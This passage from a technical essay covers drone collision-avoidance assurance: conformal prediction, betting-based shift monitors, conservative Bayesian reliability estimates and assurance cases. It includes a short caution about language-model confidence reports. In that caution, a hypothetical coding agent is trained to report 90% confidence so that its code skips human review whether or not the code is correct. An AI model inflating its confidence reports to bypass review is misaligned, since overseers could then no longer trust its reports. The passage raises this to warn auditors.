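Engineers can prevent such uneven coverage for groups they name in advance by calculating a separate *q* for each group, provided each has enough calibration cases. No method can guarantee 90% coverage for every input without further assumptions, because most exact combinations of light, weather and position never occur in the calibration data.

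The 90% is also an average over the calibration sets that the engineers might have collected. Coverage varies from set to set, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that it follows a known distribution if the cases are independent and the scores have no ties. With 99 calibration cases, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky operator could have 86% coverage for as long as it keeps the same *q*. With 9,999 cases, the standard deviation is 0.3 points.

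A certifier usually sees one calibration set, so a guarantee about that set is more useful than one averaged over possible sets. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues gives a correction that provides this. With 1,000 calibration cases, engineers would take the 940th smallest score instead of the 901st. They could then be 95% confident that their calibration set gives at least 90% coverage.

### Betting on a change

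Distribution shift breaks the guarantee without changing how the output looks. Suppose *q* is 6 metres, and low autumn sun then doubles every error. The drone still reports "plus or minus 6 metres", but the interval now contains the true value only where the old error would have been at most 3 metres. If the old error was that small in 60% of encounters, coverage has fallen from 90% to 60%.

If only the mix of inputs changes, for example because the drone flies more often at dusk, engineers can give the dusk cases in the calibration set more weight. Reweighting doesn't help if the same kind of input now leads to larger errors. In that case, the operator has to notice the change and then get new calibration data.

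The operator can use logged outcomes to test whether errors have grown. After each encounter, the operator ranks the new error among the earlier ones and converts the rank into a number *p* between 0 and 1, with small values for unusually large errors. If the cases are exchangeable and ties are broken at random, *p* is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, so a run of small values suggests that the errors have grown.

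The test treats this as a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and chooses each bet before seeing the next *p*. One possible bet multiplies the wealth by

1 + (0.5 − *p*)

A *p* of 0.1 multiplies the wealth by 1.4, and a *p* of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. While the cases are exchangeable, the average factor is 1, so no betting strategy can increase the wealth on average. The alarm sounds when the wealth reaches 1/α. Without a shift, the chance that this ever happens is at most α. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20. If many gamblers each started with 1, and more than 5% of them reached 20 and stopped there, the average wealth of the whole group would exceed 1, which is impossible in a fair game. If a shift made every *p* equal to 0.1, a gambler starting with 1 would reach 20 in nine cases.

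This limit covers the entire life of the monitor, whereas with a fixed false-alarm rate per check, the risk grows with every check.

### How long detection takes

In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) tested betting methods on neural networks that made predictions from data on medical spending, bike rentals and superconductors. They changed the relationship between inputs and outcomes, then counted how many cases each method took to raise an alarm, with a false-alarm limit of 1%. Their method took 116 to 190 cases on average, depending on the dataset, compared with 537 to 803 for a method that tracked how often the prediction intervals missed the outcome.

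Betting tests can also respond to harmless changes. In another experiment on medical spending, the researchers changed the mix of people, but coverage stayed above its 90% target. A standard betting test still raised an alarm, while WATCH, which adjusted its weights to the new mix, did not. An alarm from a standard test is a reason to investigate, but not proof that performance has fallen. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) instead uses betting to test whether a system's risk exceeds a set limit, which is closer to what a certifier wants to know.

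A change that comes late can take longer to detect, because the gambler may lose wealth on bets made before it happens. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) reduces this delay by dividing the initial wealth among many gamblers who start at different times. A gambler who starts just after the change has no earlier losses to recover.

In one experiment, an image classifier processed 8,000 clean photographs followed by heavily corrupted ones. With 1,000 reference images and α = 5%, the new method had a median detection delay of 51 images, compared with 245 for its predecessor. A drone that met one aircraft a day would need about seven weeks to encounter 51 new cases, and much of the harm from a fault could occur in that time.

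The classifier experiment monitored how widely the classifier spread its confidence across the possible labels, without using the correct answers. The test is therefore useful when the correct answers arrive late or never, but it can miss a shift that leads the classifier to make confident mistakes.

The false-alarm limit holds only if the scores meet the test's assumptions. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied models that forecast 96 time steps ahead. Two consecutive forecasts share 95 of their 96 outcomes, so their errors are not exchangeable even if nothing has changed. In simulations without a shift, this overlap raised false alarms from 2 or 3 in 60 runs to 58 or 59. Using only forecasts 96 steps apart restored the guarantee when the scoring rule stayed fixed. The drone's operator should similarly use one score per encounter, not one per video frame.

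Lasting changes can be harder to detect when a model keeps learning. Han and colleagues found that an adaptive forecaster adjusted to such a change within 96 steps, after which its errors gave little sign of it, while the errors of the original, frozen model stayed high. An operator who wants to detect these changes should therefore keep running the frozen model for comparison.

### Predicting whether a requirement will be met

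A runtime monitor often can't determine whether a run satisfies a rule in signal temporal logic until the period the rule covers ends. In *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022) get an earlier result by predicting the rest of the run and using conformal prediction to allow for errors in that prediction.

The direct method uses the rule's numerical margin, which is positive when the system satisfies the rule. For each recorded calibration run, a program predicts the margin from the first part of the run. Engineers subtract the true margin from the prediction, so a positive difference means the prediction was too optimistic. They sort the *K* differences in ascending order and take the one at position (1 − δ)(*K* + 1), rounded up, as the safety allowance *C*. During operation, the monitor clears a run only if the predicted margin is greater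 than *C*.

For example, suppose *C* is 14 metres for δ = 5%. If the program predicts that the drone will satisfy its separation rule with 20 metres to spare, the lower bound is 6 metres and the monitor clears the encounter. If the predicted margin is 9 metres, the monitor withholds clearance, and the drone can start its fallback manoeuvre early.

Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above 750 metres for the next 2 seconds. They used 5,680 calibration runs and 100 test runs, with δ = 5%. The prediction was too optimistic by more than *C* in 4 of the 100 test runs, and the monitor never cleared a run that then broke the rule. They also used a driving simulator, where a car had to stay within 2.25 metres of the centre of its lane. With only 200 calibration runs, the monitor wrongly cleared one of 100 runs under one controller and none under another.

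An indirect method puts a conformal bound around every predicted state and calculates the worst margin within those bounds. This helps engineers see which part of a rule is at risk, but it divides δ among all the time steps. For the F-16's 200 steps, each step may fail with a probability of only 0.025%, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, while the direct method could work with 19.

The guarantee limits wrong clearances to at most 5% of *all* runs, not 5% of cleared runs, because a wrong clearance requires a prediction that is too optimistic by more than *C*. If the monitor clears only 200 of 1,000 encounters, an average of 50 wrong clearances, a quarter of the cleared runs, would still satisfy the guarantee. An auditor should therefore check how often the monitor gives clearance and count the failures among the cleared runs. The 5% limit also applies only to a prediction made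 at one fixed moment. If the monitor makes a new prediction every second, the chance of at least one error during the flight can be higher.

| | Formal proof | Conformal runtime verification |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Every input in the stated set | All but a share δ of runs, on average |
| What it needs | A mathematical model and a specification | Recorded runs, a predictor and a specification |
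| Where exceptions may occur | Only outside the stated set or the proof's assumptions | In any run, including ordinary ones |
| What invalidates it | A difference between the model and the real system | A difference between the calibration runs and new runs |

The conformal method can handle systems too complex for a proof, and it needs no equations for the drone or the other aircraft. But the certifier has to accept a known error rate. A rate of 5% may be acceptable for an early warning backed by another safeguard, but not for the only protection against a collision.

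### Confidence measures for language models

Developers can obtain a confidence measure from a language model by reading the probabilities it assigns to the tokens of its answer, asking it to state its confidence as a percentage, or generating several answers and counting how many agree.

Each measure can mislead. Token probabilities depend on wording, so two phrasings of the same correct answer divide the probability between them. A confidence percentage stated by the model is also generated text, and it may not match the model's accuracy. Agreement between repeated answers shows consistency, but a model may give the same wrong answer ten times.

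Conformal prediction can use any of these measures as a score. *Conformal Cascade* (2026) applies it to systems that combine several tiers of language models. The sets of answers included the correct answer at least as often as the target required, and sometimes more often. The paper attributes this extra coverage to tied scores. Ties are likely when a score has few possible values, as when developers count how many of ten answers agree. The extra coverage is safe, but it comes from larger sets, which leave more answers for a person to sort through.

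For open-ended questions, the developer may build the prediction set from answers that the model has generated. If none of those answers is correct, no threshold will put a correct answer in the set, so the system needs the option of giving no answer or passing the question to a person.

A stated confidence becomes useful once someone has compared it with outcomes. Suppose a model labels 400 answers "95% sure" in a representative test, and 320 of them are correct. The measured accuracy is 80%, and the exact binomial lower bound is about 76% at 95% confidence. An auditor can apply these figures, rather than the stated 95%, to later answers with the same label if the model and the kind of questions stay the same.

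A model's stated confidence should not count as evidence of accuracy unless its confidence levels have been compared with actual outcomes. A comparison on general-knowledge questions is weak evidence for contract review, and one made before the provider changed the model or its instructions may no longer apply. Someone or something other than the model also has to judge which answers were right. Otherwise, the test may measure only whether the model's judgments are consistent with each other.

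Incentives can make a system's confidence reports unreliable even after a careful comparison with outcomes. Suppose a company lets a coding agent skip human review whenever it reports at least 90% confidence that its code is correct, and then trains the agent to complete more tasks. Since review can block a task, training rewards the agent for reporting at least 90% confidence whether or not the code is correct. The company would have to check the reports against outcomes again after training, including for a random sample of the code that skipped review.

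## Combining a proof and an operating record in one reliability estimate

A certifier would like a single estimate of the chance that the drone comes too close to another aircraft in its next encounter. Engineers can combine the proof, the measured errors and the log into this estimate in two ways. They can add up the chances of everything that would make the proof irrelevant. They can also treat the proof as a reason for confidence in the system before it flies, and update that confidence as the log grows.

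### Adding up the ways a proof can fail to help

Write *A* for the assumption that the distance estimate stays within 10 metres of the truth throughout an encounter. If *A* holds and the proof applies to the drone in use, the encounter is safe. An encounter can therefore be unsafe only if *A* fails or the proof does not apply. The chance that at least one of two events occurs is never greater than the sum of their chances, so

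P(unsafe) ≤ P(*A* fails) + P(the proof does not apply)

This holds even if the two problems tend to occur together.

Conformal prediction can limit the chance that *A* fails. If the drone's interval at miss rate α is no wider than plus or minus 10 metres, *A* fails in at most a fraction α of encounters on average, provided new encounters resemble the calibration cases. The earlier figure of 99% corresponds to an α of about 1%.

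The bound for an encounter depends on whether α applies to the encounter or to each decision. If the drone makes *T* steering decisions in an encounter and each has a miss rate of α, the simple bound for the encounter is *T*α, or 2% for 200 decisions at α = 0.0001. To keep the encounter at 0.0001, each decision would need an α of 0.0000005. By Lindemann and colleagues' formula, the minimum number of calibration cases for a finite bound would then rise from 9,999 to 1,999,999.

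The sum is very loose if a bad estimate tends to stay bad, because it counts the same problem up to 200 times. Engineers can avoid this by scoring each recorded encounter by its largest error. One conformal bound then covers the whole encounter, and 9,999 recorded encounters are enough for a finite bound at α = 0.0001. With exactly that many, the bound equals the largest error in the set, which may well exceed 10 metres.

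Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*. They calculate every state that a vehicle could reach if its perception errors stayed within given limits. If the errors stay within those limits for a whole trip with probability at least 1 − α, the vehicle stays within the calculated states with at least that probability.

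Perception errors often depend on what the vehicle is doing. For example, a camera image may blur at high speed. Geng and colleagues therefore divide the possible states into a few regions, give each region its own error limit, and split α among the regions instead of among hundreds of time steps. In tests on a standard hill-climbing problem and a one-tenth-scale racing car, this produced much smaller sets of reachable states than limits that varied with time. The recorded trips must come from the same controller, so retraining the drone's steering network would mean recording new encounters.

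A bound of this kind averages over encounters, so it cannot identify the dangerous ones. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate during operation how likely each of a proof's assumptions is to hold, then combine the estimates, for example by multiplying them. For a car climbing a hill, the product's expected calibration error relative to actual safety was 12.9 percentage points, compared with 24.1 and 28.5 for the two separate monitors. For an underwater vehicle, the product's error was 10.7 points, only slightly lower than the better monitor's 11.1.

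Multiplying probabilities is risky when assumptions can fail for the same reason, as Ruchkin and colleagues acknowledge. If a camera and a radio receiver each miss 1% of aircraft, and their misses are independent, 0.01% of aircraft escape both. If they miss the same aircraft, such as gliders, the figure could be as high as 1%.

The chance that the proof does not apply is harder to measure. Suppose an assessor estimates a 2% chance that the specification is wrong and a 3% chance that the deployed system differs from the proved one in a way that matters, for example through rounding. The assessor also estimates a 5% chance that another of the proof's assumptions is false, such as the assumed top speed of local aircraft. These illustrative estimates add up to 10%, which brings the bound on the probability of an unsafe encounter to 11%.

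That figure is too high to be very useful, because the sum treats every doubt as a certain failure. A drone carrying last year's network would probably still handle most encounters. Thousands of safe encounters are evidence of this, but the sum leaves them out.

### Updating belief with a clean record

Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, takes the operating record into account. A demand is an encounter in which *A* holds, and *X* is the unknown probability that the drone fails on a demand. If none of the assessor's three doubts is justified, the proof applies and *X* is 0. Let θ be the probability the assessor assigns, before any flights, to none of the doubts being justified. If the probabilities of the three doubts add up to 10%, θ is at least 90%.

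Now suppose the drone completes *n* independent demands without a failure. A system with failure probability *x* does this with probability (1 − *x*)ⁿ. The assessor wants to claim that *X* is at most *p*, but has no view on where the remaining belief, 1 − θ, should go. Belief placed below *p* would support the claim. Belief placed far above *p*, say at 0.5, would also do little harm, because such a system would almost certainly have failed by now. The worst place is just above *p*, where the claim is false but a clean record is as likely as it can be. With all the remaining belief there, Bayes' rule gives

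P(*X* ≤ *p*, given *n* successes) ≥ θ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

The θ in the denominator stands for a perfect system, which always produces a clean record. The other term stands for a system that does not meet the claim but has produced a clean record so far by chance. Assigning all the remaining belief to such a system gives the lowest possible confidence.

The table shows how many clean demands the assessor needs for 95% confidence that *X* is at most 0.0001.

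| Belief θ that the system never fails | Clean demands needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51,410 |
| 50% | 29,440 |
| 80% | 15,580 |
| 90% | 7,470 |
| 95% | 0 |
| Classical test, no prior belief | 29,960 |

The proof reduces the required testing by about three-quarters when θ is 90%. If θ is only 10%, the assessor needs far more testing than the classical test requires, because the method makes a worst-case assumption about the remaining 90%.

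Confidence also means something different in each method. In the classical test, 95% confidence means that a system worse than *p* would pass at most 5% of the time. In the Bayesian calculation, it means that after seeing the record, the assessor should assign a probability of at least 95% to *X* being no greater than *p*.

The assessor can now replace the 10% in the earlier sum. An encounter is unsafe only if the distance estimate is bad, which has a chance of about 1%, or if the system fails despite a good estimate. After 7,470 clean demands, the assessor is 95% confident that the chance of such a failure is at most 0.01%. The total is then 1.01%, almost all of it due to the camera. Further testing of the steering network would hardly change this total, so the operator should spend the money on better distance estimates.

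### Where the prior belief comes from

One objection is that θ is a judgement, and small changes to it have large effects. If the assessor doubles all three doubts, the required number of clean demands rises from 7,470 to 15,580. If the assessor halves them, θ reaches 95% and the drone needs no test flights. Few people could show with evidence that a doubt should be 2.5% rather than 5%.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) suggests basing θ on a track record. An assessor would take the fraction of similar systems, with similar proofs, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use, and lower it to allow for weaknesses in the data. Networks with formal proofs have hardly any such history yet.

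An assessor can also work backwards from the 95% claim to find how strong the belief must be. After 20,000 clean demands, a θ of 72% is enough. A certifier who doubts the 90% may still accept 72%, and if not, both sides know how much more flying is needed to support the claim.

Avoiding the judgement is also difficult. A common shortcut is a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) tested how much this choice affects the result. They kept only the total probability the uniform prior assigns to each of three ranges of failure probability, and assumed the worst case within each range.

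The claim was a probability of about 99% that the next 46 demands would all succeed. Supporting it took 4,602 failure-free demands under the full uniform prior and between 39,294 and 46,861 under the worst-case version, depending on where the researchers drew the boundary between the upper two ranges. Most of the apparent strength of the evidence therefore came from the prior's smooth shape, which nobody had justified.

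Claims about a number of future demands are often more useful to an operator than a bound on *X*. If the assessor's only prior belief is θ, the chance that the next *m* demands all succeed is at least the smallest value, over all *x*, of

(θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁺ᵐ) / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *x*)ⁿ)

For the drone, with θ at 90% and 7,470 clean demands, the probability that the next 1,000 demands all succeed is at least 99.5%. For a system that failed once in 10,000 demands, it would be only 90.5%. The drone's figure is higher because most of the assessor's belief is in a system that never fails. The estimate is lowest when the remaining 10% of belief is placed on a failure probability of about 0.00013 per demand, compared with just above 0.0001 for the previous claim. Zhao and colleagues show that reusing the worst case from one claim for another can make the result too optimistic, so each claim needs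 its own calculation.

### When perfection is not believable

A 90% belief in perfection may be reasonable for a small steering network with a proof, but it would make no sense for the camera software, which is known to be wrong in about 1% of encounters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, similarly distinguish nuclear protection systems, some of which are simple enough to contain no faults, from driving software, which nobody can expect to be fault-free.

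The assessor can instead believe, with confidence θ, that *X* is no greater than a small target ε. The confidence after *n* clean demands is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / (θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

If ε is 1 in 100,000 in the drone example, the number of clean demands needed rises only from 7,470 to 8,300. So with independent demands and no failures, assuming near-perfection instead of literal perfection makes little difference. But no amount of clean operation can then support a claim below ε, because the assessor never had a reason to believe one.

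Zhao and colleagues applied this version to self-driving cars. They asked how many miles without a fatality would give 95% confidence that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, who had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. Classical statistics, as used in a widely cited RAND Corporation study, requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% confident that the car is 100 times safer than a human driver needs 69 million, while one who is only 10% confident needs 476 million.

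The saving depends entirely on that 90%, which is a strong belief to hold about a car before it has driven on public roads. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from a simpler safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. They do not expect it to come from the learned software. Their argument therefore works best for cars in which such a subsystem can prevent accidents by itself.

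### Demands that succeed or fail together

All these calculations multiply probabilities across separate demands, which is valid only if the demands are independent. But the drone's failures might depend on some lasting condition, such as the kind of aircraft that uses the local airfield. In the extreme case, the drone handles either every demand or none. If the chance that it handles none is just over 0.0001, the drone has a 99.99% chance of a clean record, whether the record covers ten demands or ten million, so more flights would add no evidence.

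Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, calculate what happens if an assessor merely suspects that the outcomes of successive tests are linked. Their model adds one unknown, the chance that a failure follows a failure. Their example is a nuclear safety system that must fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Three hypothetical assessors start out 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the system meets this target, and each gives a 5% chance that successes and failures cluster.

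At first, worst-case confidence rises almost as fast as it would with independent tests. It then peaks and falls towards zero, even though the system has never failed. Over a long enough record, even a very reliable system should have failed at least once. An all-or-nothing system would probably still show no failures, so it becomes the better explanation of the clean record.

Belief in perfection prevents the fall, because a perfect system explains a clean record of any length. In the companion paper on correlated tests, Salako and Zhao show that confidence then keeps rising towards a ceiling. With κ as the belief that failures cluster, the ceiling is

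θ / (θ + (1 − *p*)κ)

For the drone, with θ at 90% and κ at 5%, this is 94.7%, so a 5% suspicion of clustering would make the 95% claim permanently unattainable.

If the assessor gives no weight to the possibility that the system is perfect, even a slight suspicion that the tests are not independent can greatly weaken the reliability claim. Salako and Zhao give an example with 100,000 failure-free tests and a target ε of 1 in 100,000. If the tests are certainly independent, the assessor can be 99% confident that the failure probability is below about 1 in 21,000. With a 0.35% suspicion of clustering, the same record supports a bound of only 1 in 10.

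These are worst cases, and real records may support much more. But the conditions that lead to the worst cases are ordinary. The test cases may all be easy, the method that generates them may never reach the inputs on which the system fails, or the program that checks the outcomes may miss failures. The drone's operator could reduce the risk that the test cases are all easy by testing in different regions, seasons and kinds of air traffic. A few failures can also help, because they rule out the all-or-nothing explanation. Confidence can then approach certainty, though only after many more successes.

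### Doubts that the proof and the record share

A related problem is that the proof and the record may depend on the same assumption. Suppose the operator judges each logged encounter by checking whether the drone turned when another aircraft came within 300 metres, as the specification requires. If the specification is wrong because turning sometimes increases the danger, the proof is about the wrong behaviour and the log counts those turns as successes. A longer record therefore cannot reduce the 2% doubt about the specification.

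The formula can allow for this. If *s* is the share of doubt that the record cannot reduce, the worst-case confidence becomes

θ / (θ + *s* + (1 − θ − *s*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ)

With *s* at 2%, the drone needs about 10,730 failure-free demands instead of 7,470. If the operating record also can't test the proof's other assumptions, which carry 5% doubt, *s* rises to 7% and confidence can never exceed 92.8%. With θ at 90%, the 95% claim is possible only if *s* is less than about 4.7%.

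The best remedy is a record that could have exposed the mistake in the specification. An operator could use radar to measure how close the aircraft came to each other, whether or not the drone turned as specified. A mistake in the specification would then show up as near misses.

Assessors must also avoid counting evidence twice. If someone raised θ from 80% to 90% because 2,000 test flights went well, those flights cannot also count towards the 7,470.

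### What one failure does

One failure on a demand proves that the drone is not perfect. If the assessor's confidence rested only on the possibility of perfection, the claim then has no support left, because all the remaining belief may lie above *p*. Salako and Muhammad show that in this case no number of later successes can restore the worst-case confidence.

To keep some confidence after a failure, the assessor needs a more detailed belief from the start. For example, the assessor might give a 90% probability that the drone never fails and a 9% probability that it fails on between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 demands. The lower limit is essential because, without it, the 9% could all be for failure rates so close to zero that the observed failure would almost never have happened, and the 9% would then not support the claim. The assessor must have reasons for the 9% before the failure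 occurs, because adding it afterwards would only be a way to save the claim.

Even with a more detailed prior, Zhao and colleagues' method requires 3.88 billion miles of driving to support the claim, after one fatal event, that cars have at most 4.12 such events per billion miles. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles.

An operator who has found and fixed the fault may want to start a new count. Salako and Muhammad cite 1997 work by Littlewood and Wright showing that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume the repair changed nothing. An operator who starts a new count assumes with certainty that the repair worked and introduced no other fault.

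### How the quality of the record changes the estimate

The calculations need an accurate count of failures, which a log may not provide. Suppose the drone's log records only 80% of failures. The chance that a demand leaves no recorded failure is then 1 − 0.8*x*, and the number of clean demands needed rises from 7,470 to 9,340. This correction works only if the log misses failures at random. If it misses every failure that involves a glider, no number of entries can support a claim about gliders.

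Missing detail in an operating record can affect a reliability estimate even when the failure count is correct. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a hazard. They compare assessors who know which kind of failure occurred with assessors who know only that the monitor failed. All the assessors were 90% confident in advance that the monitor failed no more than about once in 9 billion decisions.

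Ignoring the type of failure made no difference until the first failure, after which it changed the result greatly. In one comparison, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before failing. An assessor who knew the type of failure, and had evidence that neither type could be vanishingly rare, needed about 10 trillion further successes to regain 95% confidence. Assessors who ignored the type needed about a thousandth as many. An assessor who knew the type but had no such evidence could never regain that confidence.

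A log that records only "one failure" can lead to a more favourable reliability estimate than a log that also records the type of failure. A cautious assessor may be unable to rule out that a good monitor would make only one kind of mistake. If a good monitor's rare errors would all be false alarms, a single missed hazard is strong evidence that this monitor is not a good one. The assessor can't take that evidence into account if the log omits the type of failure.

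When the types of failures weren't recorded, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. With two failures of unknown type, an assessor would consider two false alarms, two missed hazards, and one of each. An operator can easily avoid having to use the lowest figure by recording the type of each failure when it happens.

But the type can be hard to decide. If a monitor makes the car brake and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually by simulation, and the result depends on how the simulation models other drivers. The study's calculations assume that the types are labelled correctly.

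Some operators have so few failures that they prefer to count a more frequent event. Makers of self-driving cars, for example, have reported how often a human driver took over, and this rate has tended to fall over time. Zhao and colleagues warn against using this rate as a measure of safety. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily and sometimes miss a danger. They may also pay less attention as the software improves, which reduces takeovers without making the car safer.

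### Carrying a record over to a new version

A clean record applies only to the version that produced it, and Salako and Muhammad limit their results to periods between significant updates. Taken strictly, this limit would prevent systems that change every month from building long records. The falling takeover rate does not solve this problem, because a trend across many versions does not show that the latest one is an improvement.

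Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise that depends on φ, the assessor's degree of belief that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to support the 95% claim about human-level safety. If φ is 100%, the new version needs no further miles. If φ is 99%, it needs about 19 million, and if φ is 80%, it needs about 170 million.

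The last figure is more than twice the 69 million that the old version needed when it had no operating record. It is higher because the prior belief that the new version is no worse than the old one is only 80%, while the prior belief that the old version met its safety target was 90%.

The same method gives similar proportions for the drone. After 7,470 clean demands with the old steering network, a retrained network needs about 2,030 more if φ is 99%, and about 19,040 more if φ is 80%. If the engineers instead rerun the proof on the new network, and the assessor's doubts still add up to no more than 10%, 7,470 clean demands on the new network alone can support the 95% claim. A new proof therefore saves more flying than a weak argument that little has changed, but a strong argument, such as one based on thorough comparison tests after a small change, can save most of the flying.

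## The assurance case and its upkeep after changes

The assessor's 10% doubt about the drone's proof covers several questions, such as whether the specification is right and whether the drone carries the proved network. Unlike the percentage, an assurance case shows how each question was answered and which evidence supports the answer, so engineers can use it to find out what a later change has undermined.

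### A small case for the drone

Engineers often draw assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a type of diagram from the University of York in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) defines six main elements. A goal is a claim, and a solution is a reference to evidence. A strategy explains how a group of goals supports the one above it. Context sets the scope of a claim, a justification gives the reason for including it, and an assumption is a statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported.

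A case for the drone could look like this:

| Element | Content | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Version 3 of the drone stays at least 100 metres from other aircraft in at least 98% of encounters | Top claim |
| Context C1 | The ODD and the list of hardware and software versions | G1 |
| Assumption A1 | Turning away at 300 metres is enough to stay 100 metres apart | G1 |
| Strategy St1 | The drone can come too close only through a bad distance estimate or a wrong steering decision | G1 |
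| Goal G2 | The drone turns away at 300 metres whenever its estimate is within 10 metres of the truth | St1 |
| Goal G3 | The estimate stays within 10 metres of the truth in at least 98% of encounters | St1 |
| Goal G4 | The steering network, treated as a formula, meets the specification | G2 |
| Solution Sn1 | The proof certificate | G4 |
| Goal G5 | The drone runs that network, and rounding cannot change its decision to turn | G2 |
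| Solution Sn2 | Hash comparison and bounds on the rounding errors | G5 |
| Solution Sn3 | Error measurements from 10,000 recorded encounters | G3 |
| Goal G6 | Encounters in service still resemble the recorded ones | G3 |
| Solution Sn4 | The flight log and monitor verdicts | G6 |

The proof supports claim G4, the uncertainty measure supports G3 and the log supports G6. G6 is written as a claim so that the log has something to support, although it would have been easier to write it as an assumption.

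SCSC cautions that drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. The link from the certificate to G4 needs very little judgement, because a small program checks it. For G5, a computer can compare the hashes, but the assessor must decide whether to trust the device that reports them. The link from the 10,000 encounters to G3 depends partly on arithmetic and partly on a judgement that future encounters will be similar.

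The step up to G1 involves the most judgement. It depends on A1 and on nobody having overlooked a third way to come too close, such as a motor failure in the middle of a turn. Hawkins and colleagues' argument pattern for a learned component similarly assumes that engineers have defined the system's safety requirements correctly, and leaves the evidence for that to the safety case for the whole system.

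### Recording the doubts

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed a stricter approach called Assurance 2.0, which they describe in detail in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024). It requires the parent claim to be true whenever the sub-claims are, whereas in many assurance cases the sub-claims only make it likely. Any condition this inference depends on becomes a side-claim, which readers can challenge separately. For the drone, the strategy's statement that there are only two ways to come too close would be a side-claim.

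Evidence enters the argument in two steps, first as a claim about what someone measured and then as a claim about what the measurement means for the system. Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate the difference with a story from the Second World War. American analysts had counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages of returning planes and 1.11 in the engines. Because the count left out the planes that had not returned, the statistician Abraham Wald concluded that engine damage was more often fatal and that the engines needed armour more than the fuselage, even though the fuselage had more holes per square foot.

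The drone's error measurements could have the same flaw. The measured error was 10 metres or less in 99% of 10,000 recorded encounters. If the recorder started only when the camera detected an aircraft, the recordings leave out every aircraft the camera missed.

In Assurance 2.0, an objection of this kind is called a defeater, and anyone can attach one to any part of the case. The claim it affects and all the claims above it then become "unsupported" rather than "false", because a flaw in the argument for a claim does not prove the claim wrong. An objection to G3 would therefore leave G1 unsupported but would not affect G2.

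The engineers then investigate. If they show the objection is mistaken, the claim regains its support. If the objection is right, they have to change the argument or the system, or accept the problem as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible.

Suppose they track 1,000 encounters by radar and find that the camera missed the other aircraft in 3 of them, so the objection was right. The exact binomial upper bound on the rate of missed aircraft is about 0.8%, and the upper bound on the rate of large errors from the original test is about 1.2%. Before rounding, the two add up to slightly less than 2%, so G3 can stay unchanged, with the radar test as additional evidence. Each bound has 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. If the camera had missed a fourth aircraft, the total would have been about 2.1%, and the engineers would have had to weaken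 the claim or improve the camera. In either case, they keep the objection and its resolution on file for later readers with the same doubt.

Assurance 2.0 also asks how much a piece of evidence adds. One measure, which Bloomfield and Rushby credit to Good and Turing's wartime codebreaking, compares the probability of the evidence *E* if the claim *C* is true with its probability if *C* is false:

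log( P(*E* | *C*) / P(*E* | not *C*) )

The result is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false. A log with no recorded violations would score close to zero if nobody had compared the distance estimates with the true distances. Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend looking for evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false. After many successful tests, another success of the same kind is unsurprising, so a different kind of evidence is usually worth more.

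### Putting a number on the whole argument

Bloomfield and Rushby assess a case in four ways: its logic, its probabilities, the objections to it and the risks that remain. They treat a confidence score as a supplement to the rest of this assessment. Other researchers have proposed scores for entire arguments. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) describes one that counts objections, so that 7|8 means the engineers have resolved seven out of eight. The score is easy to understand but gives every objection the same weight. A case's author could raise 7|8 to 97|98 by adding and answering 90 trivial objections while the one serious objection remained open.

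*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) responds to a critique by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods for scoring confidence and got implausible results from every one. In one example, confidence was 90% that engineers had dealt with the listed hazards and 85% that the list was complete, and the method gave 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway reduced confidence that the list was complete to 0.01%, the result fell only to 86.4%. With other methods, 19 strong sub-claims could hide a twentieth that was almost certainly false.

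Bloomfield and Rushby's own earlier formulas had the opposite problem. One multiplied the confidence in all the sub-claims, so ten sub-claims at 95% gave only 60%. Deleting part of an argument could therefore increase the score. They no longer recommend these formulas for general use. In their new method, the calculation depends on why the argument has several sub-claims.

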